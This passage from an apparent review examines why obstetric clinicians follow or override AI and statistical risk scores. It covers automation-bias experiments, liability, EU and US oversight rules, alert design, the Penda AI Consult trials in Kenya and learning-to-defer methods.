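Scores reached more women when nobody had to do extra work to produce them. QUiPP reached the smallest share of women, and it depended on a busy doctor or midwife opening an app and typing in a test result. Registration on the Tommy's tool rose by almost 20 percentage points once it no longer depended on the women. The Vanderbilt model should avoid this problem entirely, so missing scores would not explain a failure to improve outcomes.

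The missing figures in the last column make a disappointing trial hard to interpret. Better training might help if QUiPP had no effect because staff disregarded it, but not if they followed it and would have made the same decisions from the fibronectin result anyway. The evidence from the control hospitals favours the second explanation, but without a record of what staff did with each score, the first remains possible.

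Like any agreement rate, a count of how often staff took the recommended action would include women they would have admitted anyway. To estimate how many decisions the score changed, researchers also need to know how staff treat women with the same score when the score is hidden.

To check the accuracy of QUiPP, Watson and colleagues used stored fibronectin results to calculate scores for women at all 13 hospitals, including control hospitals where doctors had not been instructed to use the app. This gave them much of the information they needed to compare how often each group of hospitals admitted women with scores above and below 5%, but they reported only the accuracy of the scores.

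## Why clinicians follow or reject the advice

If an obstetrician sends home a woman whose QUiPP risk is 8%, the hospital's records may show the departure from the app's 5% rule but are much less likely to show the reason. Blood might have contaminated the fibronectin sample, or the woman might have decided to go home after hearing the figure. Neither is a reason to worry about the obstetrician's judgement, but it would be a concern if the obstetrician had stopped reading the app's results weeks earlier.

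### Good and bad reasons

A clinician has good reason to override a score if she knows a relevant fact that the model lacked, such as that a blood pressure reading was faulty. She can also accept the score but have good reason to reject the recommendation if the woman wants something else. Santangelo and colleagues argue that a patient's informed choice should prevail if she can make her own decisions and the option is clinically reasonable. If a midwife who doubts a high score doesn't tell the woman about it, and then records that the woman preferred to go home, the woman's choice was not informed and the midwife has made the decision.

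A shortage of beds can justify an override because it makes a needless admission more harmful. If a ward has one bed left, giving it to a woman at 6% risk may mean turning away another at 20%. Suppose the shortage doubles the harm of a needless admission from one unit to two, while the harm of a missed case stays at 19. The risk threshold for admission rises from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%, so the woman at 6% should go home even though nobody doubts her score. Training staff to trust the model would not reduce overrides of this kind.

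Habit is a worse reason to override a score. An obstetrician who has admitted every woman with early contractions for 20 years may go on doing so whatever the app shows. Experience with the score can also mislead clinicians, because people draw strong conclusions from short runs of luck. If 5% of alerts are correct, there is a 36% chance that a midwife's first 20 alerts are all false alarms. She may then stop reading them (alert fatigue), even though they are working as intended. A memorable case can instead make her too cautious. Among 100 women who each have a 1% risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one becomes ill. A midwife who looked after that woman may start admitting everyone with a low score, although one case in 100 is expected at that risk.

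Clinicians also need a good reason to follow a model. They have one if studies in similar hospitals show that the model is more accurate than clinicians with similar experience, and they have checked that the inputs are right. A trainee may therefore be right to follow a model that a consultant should question. Being busy can be a good reason too, because the model should be compared with the judgement a midwife can exercise at that moment, which may be poor at four in the morning with two women in labour. But a midwife in a hurry is also less likely to notice a wrongly entered week of pregnancy. It is a bad idea to follow a score because it saves effort, looks precise or might be useful in court, even if the score turns out to be right.

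Clinicians given the same advice can also differ widely in how often they follow it, as the ten who estimated gestational age did.

### What obstetricians and midwives in England wanted

In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) asked eight obstetricians and five midwives in England what would persuade them to use an AI system that reads the CTG. The interviews were held online during the pandemic and averaged 52 minutes. The researchers recruited through hospital trusts, social media, existing contacts and referrals from other participants, and looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

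None of the 13 clinicians interviewed had used OxSys, which was still in development. The system combines the heart trace with clinical risk factors and draws on data from 60,000 births. The interviewer described it briefly and asked the clinicians how it might change their decisions about intervening in labour.

Participants cared most about accuracy and speed, and several hoped the system would pick up problems earlier than they could. Many wanted one score that covered the whole clinical picture. One obstetrician complained that staff currently interpret the CTG first and only then consider the woman's temperature, the progress of labour and whether the baby has passed meconium. The INFANT trial's researchers had made a similar criticism of their own software.

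They also wanted evidence that the system improved outcomes in ordinary use. Most did not mind whether a university or a company had built it, though some thought their patients might. They cared more about how the developers had tested it, and asked about its sensitivity and specificity, the number and kind of women in the studies, and the circumstances in which it fails. Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians wanted to know they could rely on the system and to judge the evidence for themselves, rather than to trust it as one might trust a colleague.

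Most of these demands, if met, would give a clinician good reason to defer to the model. But they are hard to meet, because a busy midwife would have to assess a validation study. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established how well clinicians can make such judgements.

Participants repeatedly worried about blame. They described obstetrics as extremely averse to risk, partly from fear of being sued, and insisted that responsibility should stay with them. One obstetrician, worried about following false reassurance, said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay'". Dlugatch and colleagues report no matching fear of overruling a correct warning, and no fear of losing skill or being replaced. The clinicians may have been confident, or they may not have thought about these problems because they had never worked with the system.

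The researchers suggest that this sense of authority may ease concerns about clinicians deferring too much to AI, but they admit that it might not last in everyday use. Their study was part of the project developing OxSys, and the 13 participants described what they expected to do.

Other clinicians have worried more about losing skills. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads adult heart traces, found that clinicians mainly feared that future doctors would stop practising interpretation, though some thought the software could help teach it. *When technology advances faster than competence*, an article on obstetrics and gynaecology, warns that the more efficient the system is, the less the doctor needs to think.

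Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, use evidence from aviation to argue that automation can erode skills. In flight simulators, pilots became worse at complex decisions as automation increased, and their minds wandered more. The evidence on AI is weaker. The paper cites a questionnaire of more than 600 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but people who think less critically may use AI more. None of this evidence measures whether midwives lose the ability to read a CTG. If they did, deferring to the software would more often be the better choice, but they would also be less able to catch its mistakes.

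### How automation bias works

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A midwife makes a commission error if she calls for an urgent delivery because of a red alert, even though the mother's pulse matches the rate on the monitor. She makes an omission error if she sees the baby's heart rate fall repeatedly but does nothing because no red alert appears. The INFANT software's misreadings could have led to either kind of error.

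Clinicians probably follow advice partly because it changes what they look for. A clinician who has read "probably normal" may search for features that fit and stop when she finds them. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes researchers who found that physicians deferred more when they saw an AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

Fournel and colleagues add that people avoid mental effort when they can, and are less likely to take responsibility when somebody else might. They suggest that a clinician working with a machine may behave as though a colleague were also on duty. This is plausible, but most of the research they cite concerns groups of people.

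Clinicians can follow wrong advice without having automation bias. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a trainee in 65%, and she can't tell which cases the model gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, even though she will then repeat all of its mistakes. She shows automation bias when she neglects evidence that should have changed her mind. Experiments that give people wrong advice can measure how often they follow it, but usually can't distinguish this bias from reasonable reliance on a model that is more accurate than they are.

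### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The experiments in this part all come from outside obstetrics, and participants judged written cases or stored images instead of treating patients. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

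The label did not significantly affect anyone's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it. This is a reason to be cautious about the interviews in England, because what clinicians say about AI may not predict how they use its advice.

Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% got both cases right. The other physicians did worse, with 42% wrong both times and 17% right both times. Neither years of experience nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled. The study had no group without advice, so some of these physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided.

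A later American experiment did include cases without advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states between April 2022 and January 2023, The Hospitalist reports. Participants had to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each diagnosed two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

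Fournel and colleagues report that accuracy was 73% without a model, 76% with the standard one and 62% with the biased one. At those rates, clinicians would be less accurate overall with a model than without one if it behaved like the biased version in more than about one case in five. Some participants also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, but their accuracy with the biased model was still only 64%. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that these explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density.

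Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better than junior ones, but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

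Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

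| Clinicians | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Physicians in Pakistan, written cases | Correct advice | 84.9% | 73.3% (half of the cases had wrong advice) |
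| American hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | No advice | 73% | 62% |

The falls for mammograms are very large partly because they compare people given wrong advice with people given correct advice. Those given wrong advice are misled and also miss the help that correct advice provides, so the gap is wider than it would be against working alone. The American clinicians lost 11 points compared with working alone. In the fetal heart experiment described earlier, where the model's errors were real, clinicians lost between 7 and 12 points on the images it got wrong.

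The pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* recorded general practitioners' answers about skin lesions before and after they saw AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence rose by nearly 6 points. A midwife who felt surer after seeing a wrong risk score would be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

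*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial reported in 2026, tested a way to reduce the damage. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each answer by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating may have made them think harder, or they may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT.

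The advice in these experiments was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Clinicians who see a mistake once a month might be less watchful than the participants. But they can also examine the patient, repeat a test and talk to colleagues, which participants reading written cases could not do.

### Rank and time pressure

Clinicians in experiments usually decide alone, but in practice a midwife who disagrees with a score often has to persuade someone senior. Santangelo and colleagues point out that when staff and an algorithm disagree, professional hierarchy and the design of the screen may determine whose judgement prevails. Suppose a midwife thinks a trace looks worrying, but the software shows no alert and the registrar on call glances at the screen and agrees with it. The record will show that the team followed the advice, even though the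 midwife, who had watched the trace longest, wanted to override it.

Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, describe how a senior clinician under stress may fix on one feature of a case and stop registering others, even when no software is involved. Junior staff who have noticed something else may hesitate to contradict her. Hunger, tiredness, anxiety and running late all narrow her attention, and an obstetric emergency can change faster than she updates her understanding of it.

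Boitor and colleagues suggest that a warning score can interrupt a clinician's train of thought and make her look again, and a red alert might give a junior midwife the standing to insist that a consultant come. But if she disagrees with the alert, it could just as easily be another authority she has to contradict. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study from outside obstetrics, a consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question" a confident answer from an AI. Seventeen of the 22 participants worried about AI being confidently wrong.

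Time pressure favours following the advice, which usually takes no explanation. To override it, the midwife may have to recheck the inputs, examine the woman again and telephone a colleague. If that takes ten minutes and the midwife has two, she will probably follow the advice whatever she thinks of it. For this reason, Santangelo and colleagues consider a power to override inadequate if staffing, time pressure or the design of the screen makes critical review unrealistic. They add that the midwife needs the competence, information and authority to use it, and an organisation that won't punish her for departing from the advice.

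### Liability for following and for overriding

Obstetricians have more reason than most doctors to think about lawsuits. According to Santangelo and colleagues, obstetric claims made up 11% of the clinical negligence claims notified in England in 2025/26 but 55% of their value. The average obstetric claim was therefore worth about ten times as much as the average claim in other specialties.

Santangelo and colleagues found little published litigation over AI in obstetrics and gynaecology to guide clinicians, so they base their account of liability on legal reasoning. They argue that a clinician who follows an obviously implausible score without checking it is likely to be at fault. The manufacturer's responsibility grows if the software fails despite proper use. The hospital's grows if it installed the software without testing it locally or training staff, and a single injury could involve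 all three parties.

The same reasoning applies when a clinician rejects correct advice and the woman or baby is harmed. A court would ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information available. An override supported by a repeat blood pressure reading should be easier to defend than one based on a vague impression. Santangelo and colleagues add that once guidelines include a well-tested tool, unreasonably failing to use it could attract criticism. Adopting a poorly tested tool too early could also be negligent.

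Tiredness is a weak defence for wrongly following or overriding a risk model. Boitor and colleagues explain that courts do not lower the standard of care because a clinician was exhausted, though exhaustion may help explain the error. The hospital may share responsibility if its rota routinely leaves staff exhausted.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of risks that matter to them. An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes that she faced a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders becoming stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did become stuck, and the baby was left severely disabled. The ruling suggests that a British clinician who dismisses a high risk score without telling the patient may also be at fault for not disclosing the risk, if she would have wanted to know about it.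 The risk in this case came from ordinary clinical knowledge rather than software, and the ruling does not settle who is liable when a model is wrong.

Experiments with mock jurors measure what the public considers blameworthy. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors from blame.

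In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Neither experiment involved pregnancy, and both provide little evidence about England, where judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury.

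If clinicians expect to be treated this way, fear of blame will bias them toward admitting women. An obstetrician who fears a lawsuit might treat a missed case as 49 times as bad as a needless admission instead of 19 times, and would then admit women once their risk reached 2% instead of 5%. She would follow almost every high score and override many low ones, however accurate the model was. Staff in the QUiPP trial may have admitted some low-risk women for this reason, although the trial did not record their motives.

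New European rules mainly affect manufacturers. Santangelo and colleagues explain that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove. Courts will still use national law to decide whether a doctor or hospital was at fault, so the same mistake could have different consequences in different countries. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025.

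### What the rules on human oversight require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, which in practice covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It is less clear whether the Act's definition of AI covers a short fixed formula such as fullPIERS.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

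- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

The power to override is therefore only one item on the list. Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A "reject" button would not satisfy these rules if the midwife had never learned when the model fails, or if only a consultant could press it. The Act does not specify how much time or how many staff a proper review requires, so a hospital could meet the formal requirements and still leave the midwife too busy to use her authority.

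These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for some other high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage. Santangelo and colleagues note that regulators will assess AI-enabled medical devices under the existing device rules alone until August 2028.

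The scope of the high-risk rules could still change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the political agreement included a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. The European Commission has also proposed moving some medical software into lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Software that no longer needed outside approval could then be exempt from the high-risk rules.

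Under an exemption Congress created in 2016, some software for health professionals does not count as a medical device in US law if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. Being able to reject a recommendation is not enough, because a doctor can do that without knowing what it is based on.

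Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for this exemption, which rules out the ultrasound models and CTG systems described earlier. A formula with a few visible inputs is more likely to qualify. The exemption determines only whether the FDA regulates the software as a device. It does not require hospitals to give staff time to review anything. Fournel and colleagues also criticise separate FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, which they say never mentions automation bias or the loss of clinical skill.

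Professional bodies in obstetrics have mostly offered principles rather than tests for judging overrides. *Managing maternity*, a paper that committee members of the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) reviewed and approved, calls human oversight irreplaceable and warns that future staff could lose the ability to reason clinically. It also acknowledges that people will struggle to monitor opaque systems in real time, and recommends designs with additional safety nets. It sets no standard for judging whether a particular override is adequate. The Tommy's tool, developed by a centre led by the UK's professional colleges, has a more specific rule, the one-way override, but that rule applies only to the tool itself.

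## Designing the display, the alert and the override

The design of the screen affects how well a midwife can use her authority to override a risk score. Designers choose whether she records her own judgement before seeing the score, what form the score takes, how often alerts interrupt her, whether an alert comes with a recommended action, and who has to respond. Researchers have tested few of these choices in maternity care, so most of the measured results below come from breast imaging, kidney transplant care and general clinics in Kenya.

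### What obstetric clinicians asked for

*Human Factors Methods in Developing AI and Machine Learning High-Risk Prediction Models* (Mosaly, Tracton and colleagues, 2025) describes an American project to build pregnancy risk tools inside Epic, a widely used electronic record system. It cites a review that found 734 studies of models predicting serious maternal illness or death. Only 39 gave enough detail to judge the predictions, and none of those described or evaluated use by clinicians.

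The team interviewed obstetric staff, observed their work and asked them to vote on their most important daily goals when using Epic. Communicating with the patient came first with 11 votes, ahead of evaluating her (nine) and documenting her condition (seven). Staff wanted AI to summarise the huge, disorganised records that arrive from other hospitals and to help with their notes. They were sceptical of AI that makes medical decisions, worried about unnecessary alerts, and wanted transparency and control.

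The clinicians also said that very few conditions in obstetrics are rare, ambiguous or hard to predict. A clinician who believes this has little reason to look at a risk score. The low positive predictive values for pre-eclampsia suggest that at least one common complication is harder to predict than they think.

These are preferences, and the team had not finished testing its prototypes. The abstract states that transparent outputs and streamlined workflows "significantly improve clinician trust and utility", but the paper contains no measurements to support this.

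Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, asked 15 gynaecologists in the UK and the Netherlands what they would want to know about an AI tool. The example tool was software that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans, so the study concerns gynaecology rather than pregnancy. Ten attended a workshop where they sorted 28 published design recommendations into groups. Six gave interviews, including one who had attended the workshop.

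Before the hospital introduced the tool, they most wanted to know why they needed it, how well it had performed in evaluations and how it would fit into their work. They cared less about explanations of how the model had reached a particular result. One wanted an interface that gave plenty of background at first and, after about ten uses, showed little more than the result. This would save time but, just as the user was becoming less watchful, it would also remove information that might expose an error.

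Staff preferences help predict which tools staff will use, but the gestational age experiment suggested that they are a poor guide to which tools improve decisions.

### Judging before seeing the score

If a midwife records her own judgement before she sees the score, she has a chance to notice things before the score influences her. Her recorded judgement can also be used to measure how often she later defers to the score.

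There is only indirect evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they record their own judgment before seeing the advice. The physicians mentioned in the previous section deferred more when they saw the advice first, but reducing deference helps only when the advice is wrong. The dermatologists described in the first section answered before they saw the AI's advice, and then rejected most of its valid corrections.

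The timing of advice also matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. A language model checks the clinician's notes during the visit and comments on possible mistakes, so the clinician has already written down a decision when the advice appears. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable going back on it. The developers therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record.

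A maternity service could likewise ask for the midwife's judgement after she has assessed the woman but before they discuss a plan. The main drawback is the time this takes, which at 20 seconds per woman would be ten minutes in a clinic of 30 women. Asking at a random tenth of visits would take less time and still show how often the score changes decisions. The service should not ask only when the score is high, because midwives would soon learn that being asked meant a high score.

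### Probability, category, confidence and explanation

A percentage lets a midwife use a different threshold for each action, as the expected-cost rule requires. A category such as "high" has one threshold built in and doesn't show how far above it the woman is. In the Brooklyn example, "high risk" would have covered 555 of 1,000 women, whose average risk was under 5%. A message such as "about 5 in 100, compared with 3 in 100 for all women at this stage" would be harder to misread, but it would be misleading if the model were badly calibrated. Showing a woman's risk rank, such as "in the top tenth", is safer until the hospital has checked the model's calibration on its own patients.

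Some displays add a confidence score, which estimates how likely the model's answer is to be correct. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested this with 28 American professionals involved in breast cancer care, mostly radiologists, who classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without help, they saw ten with the model's classification, ten with its classification and probabilities, and 20 on which the software also marked the suspected tumour. The model was right about 81% of the time.

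When the model's highest probability was below 90%, participants trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. When the probability was 90% or more, their accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance, though they did not measure it directly. They also write in the abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.169).

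The accuracy result may be a reporting error. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). If both p-values were correct, the high-confidence estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, although the two were about equally precise for every other outcome. Swapping the p-values would remove the discrepancy. The significant fall would then be the one with low confidence, perhaps because the model was less sure about harder images, and the experiment would offer little evidence that high confidence causes over-reliance.

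The fetal heart experiment described earlier is better evidence that confidence scores can cause over-reliance, because the clinicians judged the same images with and without the scores.

Explanations have had mixed effects. In earlier studies that Rezaeian and colleagues review, explanations increased trust in a mushroom-picking task but had no significant effect on trust or behaviour in an income-prediction task. In their own experiment, participants reported more stress when the software first marked the suspected tumour. In the gestational age experiment, explanations helped some clinicians and hurt others.

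Facts that a midwife can check may be more useful than a picture of the model's reasoning. A display could show, "Blood pressure 150/95, taken nine days ago; no urine result." She would then know to repeat the reading and test the urine before acting on the score. This idea follows from the broken-leg argument and still needs a trial. Showing the inputs would take up screen space, and a long list could hide the one that matters.

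### How often to interrupt

A hospital can avoid alert fatigue by never interrupting staff with alerts. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, tested this approach at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The PRIMA-AI trial randomised 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, doctors could open a separate tab in the patient's record to see the estimated risk of losing the kidney within a year.

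The researchers hoped that doctors would talk to more patients about their options if the transplant failed. After a year, 14 of 36 patients in the group with scores (39%) recalled such a conversation, compared with 16 of 40 in the other group (40%). No other measured outcome differed significantly.

The model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.92, but few doctors used it. One reported checking the score at every visit, and the others at no more than 30% of visits. They said they had little time, saw no need for the score, saw no immediate consequence of it, had to open another tab to see it, and received no alert when the risk was high.

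PRIMA-AI could have missed a modest benefit. Osmanodja and colleagues had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10–15% of the control group to have the conversation. Doctors were already having it with 40% of that group, which left less room for the score to make a difference.

AI Consult interrupts far more often. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. A yellow alert shows a bell that she can ignore, and a green tick means the software found no problem. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

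Early versions of the software raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The developers also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of half-written notes, which produced another. Even after these changes, at least one category was red on its first check in about 35% of visits by the end of the study, down from 45% at the start.

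These interruptions may lengthen visits. According to iAfrica, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Over 20 patients, a difference of that size would add more than an hour. In a later trial of the same tool, described below, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool's effect on visit length is unclear.

Pregnancy involves repeated visits, so a woman whose risk stays at 8% could trigger the same alert each time. Osmanodja and colleagues suggest alerting clinicians when a patient's risk crosses a set level or rises substantially between visits. This would reduce repeat alerts, but a midwife who missed the first one would not get another unless the risk rose again.

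### Attaching an action and choosing who responds

An alert that suggests an action saves the midwife from working out what to do next. The doctors in Berlin received only general advice to consider discussing the risk with the patient. Osmanodja and colleagues propose linking high scores to specific steps, such as a referral or an education programme.

In an American cancer trial by Manz and colleagues, clinicians received weekly lists of high-risk patients, emails comparing them with their peers, and text messages prompting them to discuss patients' wishes. These conversations became more common, and fewer patients had drug treatment for their cancer in the last two weeks of life. The trial tested all three measures together, so it can't show which of them worked.

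A button that orders a repeat blood pressure check would be a sensible default because the check is quick and harmless. It would be riskier to make booking an induction the default, since a tired clinician may accept whatever is already selected. Attaching a single action to an alert also applies the same threshold to every woman, including those who live far from the hospital or would prefer a different action.

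Someone also has to receive the alert. The American obstetric staff whom Mosaly and colleagues interviewed said that secure chat was useful only during working hours and that teams had no way to track urgent messages. An alert sent to an obstetrician who has gone home may therefore reach nobody. It would be safer to send the alert to a specific person on duty, then to a colleague if the first person has not responded within, say, 15 minutes. This depends on staffing as much as software, because the colleague must have time to respond.

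Requiring users to acknowledge an alert does not ensure that they act on it. AI Consult users had to acknowledge red alerts, but in the first weeks they left about as many problems uncorrected as colleagues who could not see the alerts.

### What changed when Penda supported its staff

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of its 15 Nairobi clinics access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025.

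During the first month, clinicians received training but little further encouragement. From March, clinicians who used the tool well coached their colleagues, and managers told clinicians how their responses to red alerts compared with their peers'. Penda also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Independent physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. Clinicians with AI Consult made errors less often than those without it, by the amounts shown in the table.

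| Type of error | First month (95% confidence interval) | With active support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert also fell from 35–40% to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

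Only the comparison with colleagues was randomised, not the one between periods. Penda also made the software faster during the first month, because slow responses were delivering advice too late. The improvement could therefore come from the coaching, the faster software or practice. For treatment errors, a rough calculation gives p = 0.07 for the difference between the two periods, so chance is another possible explanation.

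Some of the benefit may also come from better notes, because the reviewers judged only what clinicians had written. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

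Penda's incentives rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts whether or not the software was right. When the final treatment check was red, the reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits, so in roughly a third they saw no serious error for the clinician to correct. A maternity unit that ranked midwives by how often they followed alerts would discourage justified overrides along with careless ones.

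*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial without extra incentives to use it. The trial randomised 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio favoured AI Consult at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this was not statistically significant.

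This trial doesn't show that the missing incentives explain the result. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small improvement. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the alerts. Better notes did not measurably improve health, which is a reason for caution about the earlier study's main results.

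### Learning to defer

Instead of showing every score to a clinician, a hospital could divide the cases between the clinician and the model. Learning to defer is a way of training software to make that division. It tries to solve the problem

$$\min_{h,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(h(x),y) + r(x)\,(\ell(m,y)+c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the woman's record, $y$ is her outcome, $h(x)$ is the model's decision and $m$ is the clinician's. The loss $\ell$ is the harm a decision does, given the outcome. The routing rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if it stays with the model, and $c$ is the penalty for using the clinician's time. Training chooses $h$ and $r$ together, so the model can be fitted mainly to the cases it will keep.

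In a hypothetical clinic of 1,000 women, 200 have recently moved from another hospital and have incomplete records. Harm is measured in the units used earlier, where a needless admission counts as one unit.

| | Women | Harm per 100 women if the model decides | Harm per 100 women if a midwife decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 800 | 40 | 55 |
| Incomplete records | 200 | 90 | 60 |

The total harm is 500 units if the model decides for every woman and 560 if midwives do. Sending only the women with incomplete records to a midwife reduces it to 440, not counting the midwife's time. If that time is valued at more than 30 units per 100 women, it is better to let the model decide for every woman.

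The rule does not send the midwife every case in which the model is unsure. If she lacked the same information and so also caused 90 units of harm per 100 women with incomplete records, sending those women to her would not reduce harm.

This is hard to apply in maternity care because the staff change. The software learns about midwives' decisions from last year's records, but the midwife on duty tonight may be newly qualified or from an agency. It could learn a separate rule for each midwife, but it would have no data on new staff, and midwives might reasonably object to software that grades them individually. The system may also change midwives' skills, because those who see only the difficult cases get less practice at recognising a normal pregnancy.

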